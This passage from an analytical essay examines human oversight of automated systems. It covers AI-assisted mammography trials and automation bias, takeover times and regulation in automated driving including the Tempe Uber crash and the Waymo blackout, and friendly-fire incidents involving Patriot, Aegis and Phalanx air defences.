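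After this adjustment, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were slightly lower with AI. In the raw figures, detection was 6.4 against 6.0, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The adjusted results held up in a series of checks, but the finding on recalls clearly depends on the adjustment. MASAI deserves more weight on that point. (People from Vara, the company that makes the software, were also among PRAIM's authors.)

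PRAIM's more useful contribution is an alert called the safety net. The radiologist first reads the mammogram with no marks from the AI. If the radiologist judges it normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, which helped to diagnose 204 cancers, about one in eight of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody knows yet how many of the rejected alerts also pointed to cancers.

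Here the person makes a judgement before the machine checks it, whereas in MASAI the person starts with the machine's score and checks that. The order matters because seeing the machine's answer first can influence a person's judgement.

### What wrong suggestions do to a radiologist

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. The researchers chose a rating to show beside each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

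| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly h in the earlier formula, the share of the machine's errors that a person catches. With the invented costs used there, a check by an inexperienced radiologist adds about 1 unit per action, and a check by a very experienced one adds about 6.4. A hospital that saw its junior staff were right 80% of the time, and assumed they would also catch 80% of the machine's errors, would value their check at 13 units instead of about 1. The three groups perform almost equally well when the machine is right, so a hospital can't learn what its human check is worth by watching it on ordinary days.

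The experiment probably isn't a good guide to the size of the effect in practice. It was small, no patient depended on the answers, and a real product with 30% of its suggestions wrong wouldn't stay in use for long. A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't always change the woman's care. But a later pilot study with a commercial AI, reported by AuntMinnie in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, found something similar. Ten readers saw the same 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking cameras showed that they looked at those images slightly less. When the AI wrongly flagged healthy women, however, the readers recalled fewer of them than they had without it.

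Radiologists in MASAI did better with AI, which is consistent with this finding if the AI is usually right. Relying on it then improves the results overall, even though radiologists catch fewer of its mistakes. Lång and colleagues designed MASAI to make use of this bias. They expected a low score to make readers less inclined to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them look harder. They also warn that evidence of safety could make radiologists rely on AI too much over time. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. This seems sensible given Dratsch's results, although experience offered only partial protection in that study.

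### Letting the AI clear mammograms alone

If radiologists rarely find anything in examinations they know the AI scored low, a programme could let the AI clear those examinations with no human reader. Three sets of published figures can be used to estimate how many cancers this would miss. The Norwegian row comes from *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, which applied an AI system to old mammograms.

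| Examinations the AI would clear | Share of all examinations | Cancers missed, of those radiologists found | Missed per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, scores 1–7 | 76% | 6 of 244 (2.5%) | 15 |
| PRAIM, tagged "normal" | 57% | 45 of 2,881 (1.6%) | 10 |
| Norway, lowest 70% of scores | 70% | 107 of 5,977 (1.8%) | 11 |

Leaving low-risk examinations unread would therefore miss something like 10 to 15 more cancers per 100,000 women. The MASAI figure is based on only six cancers and could easily be half or twice as large. If MASAI had left examinations with scores of 1 to 7 unread, its radiologists would have done about 81% fewer readings than under double reading, instead of the 44% fewer they actually did. The saving in time would be smaller, because low-risk examinations are quick to read. PRAIM's radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67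 seconds on the others, so leaving the normal ones unread, almost 60% of the total, would have saved a little under half of their reading time.

By these figures, it takes about 5,000 human readings of MASAI's low-scoring mammograms to find one cancer. Programmes that employ a second reader, as European guidelines recommend, already do 2,300 readings for each extra cancer found. The low-scoring mammograms therefore need about twice as many readings per cancer, which is less efficient but not unreasonable.

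One reason to let the software clear mammograms it tags normal is that this would reduce false alarms. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving those mammograms unread would have spared nearly 1,900 healthy women a recall but missed the 20 cancers. It would also free radiologists for other work. Jessie Gommers, the final MASAI report's lead author, told AJMC (2026) that easing their workload might shorten patients' waiting times. Where women with suspicious findings wait weeks for a specialist, radiologists' time spent on their care could well do more good than time spent checking the lowest-risk mammograms.

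Most people will first object that a radiologist would have seen some of the missed cancers quite easily. In the Norwegian data, both radiologists had scored 12 of the 107 above 2 on a five-point scale of suspicion. A low AI score also doesn't mean that the woman is healthy, since the same 70% of examinations included about a third of the interval cancers. Two radiologists had missed those too, so clearing them by machine would be no worse than current practice, but better readers might have found some.

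Software that analyses only the images also has no information about symptoms, such as a lump the woman has felt. Among the MASAI women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, and a programme without readers would need another way to identify these cases. On responsibility, Lång and colleagues regard the radiologist's final say as a practical way to meet legal requirements and describe the legal and ethical position of AI that reads alone as uncertain.

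Monitoring would be difficult too, because misses are too rare for a random sample to catch many. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, the AI clears 76,000, and a radiologist reads a random 5% of those as a check. At MASAI's rate, the radiologist would find less than one cancer on average in these 3,800 readings, so the miss rate could double without anyone noticing for years. Interval cancers would reveal more, but up to two years late. A quicker method is to run each new version of the software on stored mammograms whose outcomes are already known, and the MASAI researchers are keeping theirs for this purpose.

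A trial published in March 2026 tested the proposal directly. According to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, the mammograms of 31,301 women were read both by two radiologists as usual and by a system in which the AI cleared low-risk examinations and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower with the AI. OncoDaily reports in *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls also rose by almost 15%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Clearing examinations may still have led to missed cancers, because AI support on the remaining third could have found enough extra cancers to hide the loss. A programme could use that support and still have radiologists read every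 examination.

All of these arrangements leave recalls to people because the AI's high scores are wrong much more often than its low ones, even though a wrongly cleared cancer is usually worse than a needless recall. In MASAI's first report, the low scores were almost always right, but radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women with the highest scores, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. If the AI had recalled all 490 by itself, it would have alarmed hundreds of healthy women.

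### Who decides how many misses are acceptable

So far, researchers have mostly made this decision, with the approval of ethics committees. The MASAI team could have halted the trial if detection had fallen from an expected 5 per 1,000 to 3. Given the rate in the control group, their 20% margin for interval cancers allows about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women. The 10 to 15 cancers that AI clearance might miss would fit within that margin even if all became interval cancers. Fitting within the margin doesn't make the missed cancers acceptable to the women concerned, who had no part in choosing it. Their only choice was to opt out of the trial, which 172 of 106,106 did.

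For routine screening, the decision belongs to whoever writes the programme's rules. Germany has a binding national guideline, and Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI may replace double reading, after an assessment of risks, benefits and legal implications. Such a guideline would have to cover the software's thresholds. PRAIM's software was meant to tag about 60% of examinations as normal, and the number of missed cancers depended on that workload target. A guideline could instead set the highest acceptable number of missed cancers and accept whatever reduction in workload that allowed.

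### Trials and approvals so far

MASAI is complete, and other large studies have tested different arrangements. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI read every woman's mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and that AI alone found 2% fewer, with a range of 7% fewer to 4% more. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The same review advises against averaging the major trials because they were designed to answer different questions. In a Danish screening programme that introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, though this wasn't a randomised comparison.

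*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara has a European CE mark and approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Vara's product is CE-certified as a device that assists radiologists. Approval lets a company sell its software, but a screening programme must still decide how many people should read each mammogram. In Europe, it must also consider the AI Act's duty of human oversight.

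It has to revisit that decision when the software changes. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening.

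## Automated driving and handing control back to a person

Someone in an automated car may have only a few seconds to take over. SAE International, which writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2 to 4 differ mainly in who has to watch the road. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch constantly and intervene when needed, even without a warning. At Level 3, the car monitors the road and the driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no help from anyone inside it in the places and conditions its makers designed it for.

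### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time was measured from the warning, or from the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of 520 group averages was 2.72 seconds. Those averages had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a one-minute countdown, so its drivers had little reason to hurry.

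The 1.45 seconds describes differences between groups but not between the individuals within them, so it isn't enough to calculate how many drivers would miss a five-second deadline. Zhang and colleagues say that their data can't show how much warning is safe, because crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted. Only five of the studies used a real car. In some studies, drivers who were short of time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

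*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts distractions by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average to the time drivers took to take over, whereas looking at something hands-free, such as a film on a fixed screen, added only about 0.3 seconds.

People were also one second faster on their second takeover, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Drivers therefore probably take over faster in experiments than on real roads. A volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen before the session ends, while someone whose car requests a takeover twice a year has had little practice and isn't expecting it.

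### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving cars that keep their lane without supervision. It covers roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and switches off any film or game on its built-in screens. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually means stopping. After a severe failure, it can begin the manoeuvre immediately.

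Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time. It is also consistent with two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues describe. According to one, ten seconds is adequate, and according to the other, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. It has to drive that distance safely by itself, so it can't hand over a danger it has only just detected. The regulation therefore leaves emergencies to the machine. If a slower car cuts in and holds its speed, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

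v/12 + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. (The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.) For a car at 60 km/h and another that cuts in at 40 km/h, this comes to about 0.8 seconds, less than a third of the average takeover time.

If the driver has fallen asleep, the car should therefore stop rather than crash. Stopping in a lane of fast traffic is itself dangerous, so the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

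### The collision in Tempe

Uber's test cars in 2018 relied on people in almost the opposite way. The software drove the route, but the main protection in an emergency was an operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The timeline below comes from the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

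| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
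| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible | |
| 1 | Holds back from braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although operators routinely encountered them and Uber trained its staff to expect them.

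When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. The operator could use that second to take over, but she got no alert when it began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. By then, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision.

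Uber reduced the machine's false alarms by relying on the operator to catch the real emergencies. She had about a second to do so, but drivers take more than two seconds on average.

The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but in a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, the standard car also either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

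The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

This seems right, but the margin was small. The NTSB calculated that the car could have stopped in time if she had braked within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. That figure looks too low, because the calculation seems to leave out that a car covers less ground while braking than at a steady speed. Based on the distances in the report, she had about 2.6 seconds. In experiments where drivers got no warning, Zhang and colleagues found an average response time of 2.40 seconds. An operator with her foot already above the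 brake might respond faster, and braking too late to stop would still have reduced the force of the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision and a lack of measures against complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, leaving one person to watch the road and record events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, and although supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Uber should have realized from these violations that its operators were a less reliable safeguard than it had planned.

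Elish's "moral crumple zone" only partly fits this case. The operator had the power to prevent the death, unlike someone whose only role is to take the blame. But Uber had built a system in which a moment's inattention could kill someone, and did little to check whether its operators were paying attention.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and left Volvo's braking system on. A new camera alerted the operator and a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and to brake even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber gradually removed the one-second delay.

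### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Someone who watches a machine that almost never fails gains very little by paying attention. The operator in Tempe had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Looking at a phone was entertaining every time and almost never had bad consequences.

The NTSB cites experiments in which people became complacent while monitoring several simulated industrial systems or controlling air traffic. It found similar behaviour in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. The research it reviews found that people are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare, although they are less complacent in simple tasks. Operators of missile defences face the same risk, and they may wait far longer for something to happen.

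An alert makes the job much easier. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the Tempe operator that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, which is close to the average in the meta-analysis. She responded adequately to that alert, but the evidence gives little reason to expect people to remain watchful for hours when a failure may come without warning.

So h, the share of errors a person catches, can fall as the machine improves. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error once in 100 trips and its operator catches 80% of the errors. One trip in 500 then ends badly. If engineers halve the error rate but the operator relaxes and catches only half of the remaining errors, one trip in 400 ends badly, which is worse than before. If they cut the original error rate by 90%, one trip in 1,250 ends badly, even if the operator catches only 20% of the errors.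 These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why risk may be highest when a machine is reliable enough that people stop watching it but not reliable enough to run unsupervised.

The alternatives are to make the person watch better, as Uber tried to do with its cameras, or to stop relying on the person to watch. Regulation 157 takes the second approach for the motorway systems it covers. Driverless taxis require that approach because nobody is in the driver's seat.

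### When a whole fleet asks for help

Waymo's robotaxis handle emergencies themselves but can send questions to remote staff when a situation is unclear. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights across a third of the city, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

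Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, in an account reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). But the requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

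Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. This is plausible, since the traffic lights had failed for everyone, but the outage doesn't account for all the harm. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports from a city hearing that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews.

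Even a quick check by a person can bring a fleet of automated cars to a halt. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff, who each need 30 seconds to answer a question and so can together answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks one question an hour, which is about 17 a minute across the fleet, and hardly any car has to wait.

When the power fails, each moving car reaches a dark signal every two minutes and requests confirmation at one in five of them. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 40. The queue grows until 600 cars are stopped in the street, each waiting about 15 minutes for an answer. It then stops growing, because the 400 cars still moving send only 40 requests a minute.

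To keep up, the company would need at least 50 staff, most of them idle on an ordinary day. Telling staff to hurry would shorten the queue, but a hurried check may be worth little. The company could also have its cars ask at only 8% of dark signals, which would cut the questions to about 40 a minute. Waymo seems to have chosen something like this. It is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Whether this is safe depends on how often the staff's answers prevented a mistake, a figure Waymo's account doesn't include.

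The earlier formula gave doing nothing a value of zero. In traffic, its value can be well below zero, because a stopped car may block an ambulance. A car that pulls over before asking a person for help does less harm while it waits, if it can find somewhere to stop.

Stopped cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, published a comment noting that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is hard if the company treats each car as a separate case.

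Waymo told Reuters that its confirmation process dated from early deployment and that the company was now adapting it to the size of its fleet. In Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), two outside experts, Cummings and Koopman, argue that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. This seems sensible, because a test of one car, or even fifty, can't show what happens when a whole fleet needs the same person at once.

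### How safe an automated car should be

Some people would allow automated cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver. Road crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, so cars that were only 10% safer could save about 4,000 lives a year if they replaced all human driving. On this view, more people would die if we waited for much better cars.

Others want automated cars to be much safer than the average human driver, partly because that average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or texting. A sober, careful driver who switched to a car that was only as safe as the average driver would be taking a greater risk than before. Pedestrians would bear some of the risk without having chosen the car. A large margin also allows for errors in measuring safety.

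Such errors are likely because the comparison is difficult. Waymo compares its own crash rate with that of human drivers in the places where it operates, and reports far fewer injuries per mile. The result depends on the human benchmark, because police records omit many minor crashes and robotaxis don't drive the same mix of roads and hours as everyone else. A raw count of crashes can also mislead. Before Tempe, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. That record gave almost no information about how the software would deal with a pedestrian.

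Death rates are even harder to compare because deaths are so rare. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule from earlier, a company would need around 250 million miles without a death to be confident that its cars were no worse. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or up to 560,000 miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, its true death rate could have been more than 400 times the human one. The NTSB told the US government that manufacturers' road tests can't demonstrate safety, and that developers should define what counts as safe before testing on public roads.

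United Nations Regulation 157 instead sets requirements for how the car behaves in particular situations. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For some of the system's duties, the regulation uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. It also sets specific tests. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who walks across in front of it.

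A rule like this would have exposed the fault in Uber's software without relying on death statistics, because a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk is an easy hazard to foresee. The weakness is that someone has to think of the situations beforehand. The regulation itself states that a car might not avoid every collision outside the conditions it describes.

The two approaches work best together, because a low crash rate can hide a failure in one kind of situation, and a car can pass every listed test but still do badly in situations nobody listed. Even together, they wouldn't necessarily have caught the problem in San Francisco. Waymo had foreseen that a traffic light might go dark, and its cars could cross an intersection when one did. Crash statistics don't include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late. To prevent a repeat, a city could require a company to show how long its cars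 would wait for an answer if all the lights in a district failed at once, and how many would block the road while they waited.

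## Air defence and nuclear launch, where warning is short

A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and navies have let machines fire by themselves in that situation for more than forty years. A US president who hears that Russian missiles are on their way may have less than ten minutes to choose a response, because a missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to arrive and one from a nearby submarine can take half that or less. Yet the United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people must stay in control of nuclear launches. How much control people should have therefore can't depend on urgency alone.

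### How people control an automatic air defence

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. Once the crew puts it in automatic mode, it searches for targets, tracks them and fires without human approval. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 km, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. Drivers of automated cars take two or three seconds just to respond to a request to take over, so a sailor might manage to press a button in five seconds but could hardly find out what the object was. The crew therefore exercises most of its control beforehand, by choosing when to turn on automatic mode, which directions the gun may fire in, and how fast and how directly an object must approach to count as a target. The crew can also make the gun hold fire.

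The decision to enable such a weapon can determine whether someone is killed. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's range.

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, controls missiles with a much longer range. Its crew can write rules in advance that combine criteria such as an object's position, speed, altitude and reply to a friend-or-foe signal. Depending on the settings, the system either prepares an engagement and waits for approval or fires at anything that meets the criteria. A separate switch can block firing even if the software orders it. A captain can therefore keep tight control when the threat is low and loosen it when expecting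 missiles from a particular direction.

Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, gives its operators a cruder choice. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a person approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

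The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks it suited Safeguard because in a nuclear war people would accept a very high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many aircraft that are harder to identify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Those engagements were too fast and complicated for a person to approve each step. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with the system and then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automatic operation. Twelve years later, an Army investigator told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

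### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery seemed to be the target, so its crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The aircraft hadn't answered the battery's friend-or-foe query, possibly because of a fault on board. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew couldn't get a fuller picture of the sky from headquarters, where someone might have had time to tell them that a British aircraft was on its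 way home.

Commanders responded by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, they wanted to leave the system in automatic mode but get a second look before it fired. On 2 April, interference between radars produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for them to prepare. The batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

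The standby rule was meant to put a person back in the loop, but it gave one command two meanings, "get ready" and "fire". Whether the officer was making a choice depended on a setting that he either didn't know about or forgot under pressure. He had the authority, and perhaps the time, to stop the system, but he lacked what Boardman and Butcher call understanding of the system.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same thirty days, so Patriot's two mistakes amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of its eleven engagements. Friendly aircraft were so common, and enemy missiles so rare, that even a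 very low rate of misclassification produced a high share of wrong shots. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, and that one error in a million would be enough to cause a loss.

Under the earlier formula, nine right engagements outweigh two wrong ones if shooting down a friendly aircraft does less than 4.5 times as much harm as stopping a missile does good. The harm may well have been below that limit. A single Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in 1991, and in 2003 commanders were worried about chemical warheads. But the Army could also have kept Patriot on and changed how it was run. With just eleven engagements in a month, people could have given each one a lot of attention, provided they had the information and skill to judge it in the time available.

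Their training hadn't prepared them for that. The Defense Science Board found that crews were taught to trust the software, which would make sense in a heavy missile attack. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied". In the formula, h (the share of wrong actions that the checker catches) was probably close to zero. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The US military had long required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it, and he says people considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

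An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since both crews had done what the Army taught them. His view seems right, because the officer was trying to follow a new safety procedure that made a mistake easy, whereas the operator in Tempe broke a rule against using her phone.

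### What changed after the losses

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, first reacted by forbidding batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Warning of a ballistic missile is often too short for people to exercise that much control, so Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

The Defense Science Board asked for changes that would improve the decision as well as slow it down. It wanted crews to have more control over Patriot's main actions, through new software, displays and training. It also wanted air defence systems to share what they detected. The friend-or-foe equipment had performed badly in exercises for years, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Planners agree on a corridor beforehand, so it adds no delay when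 a crew has to decide, but an enemy who discovers it could use it too.

The U.S. Army said in 2004 that it had improved Patriot by changing its hardware, software and tactics. By 2017, according to Hawley, trainees were learning to question the system's classifications, and more people oversaw each decision to fire. But courses were hardly longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, mistakes like those of 2003 still happened, especially when events did not go as planned.

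He considers automatic operation necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. In such an attack, an operator who trusts the system too little can do as much damage as one who trusts it too much. He advises letting crews learn from experience which situations the system handles well. This calibrated trust is hard to acquire in a unit that may never fire a shot.

### When people misidentify the target

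Leaving these decisions to people would not necessarily have served the Army better. People made the decision in a 1988 case, and the result was far worse. On 3 July that year, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain had a little under four minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft. He authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

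According to the Navy's investigation, data from the Vincennes's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship. One of them had also linked the airliner to a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The ship broadcast warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't receive. The investigators thought people under stress had made the information fit the attack they were expecting.

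The crew had some reason to expect an attack. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark never fired back, and its Phalanx was on standby. A captain in the Gulf therefore had a recent example of how hesitating could get sailors killed.

Aegis had the correct altitude, so an automatic rule to fire only at descending targets might have saved the airliner. But Aegis wasn't necessarily more reliable than the crew, because its radar couldn't distinguish an airliner from a fighter either. A person with a flight timetable could have identified the aircraft, so the crew and Aegis could each have corrected the other's mistakes.

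A similar failure occurred in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 local time, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier it was escorting. The missiles destroyed one and narrowly missed the other. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. According to The Washington Times (2025), the aircraft appeared to the crew as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them, and the captain understood the situation too poorly to correct the mistake. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence outlet, notes that the investigation also found problems with the ship's friend-or-foe equipment. The U.S. Navy blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning colleagues who speak up firmly when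 they think the captain is wrong.

| Incident | What the system showed | What people did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Fired in self-defence | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that didn't exist | Made the launchers ready, without realising that one would fire | 1 |
| Flight 655, 1988 | An aircraft that was climbing | Believed it was a fighter descending to attack | 290 |
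| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown contacts | Fired despite other signs that they were friendly | 0 |

Several of these failures involved human approval. In 2003 people accepted a wrong classification, and in 1988 they misread a correct altitude reading. An extra approval step would have helped in either case only if it had brought in someone with better information.

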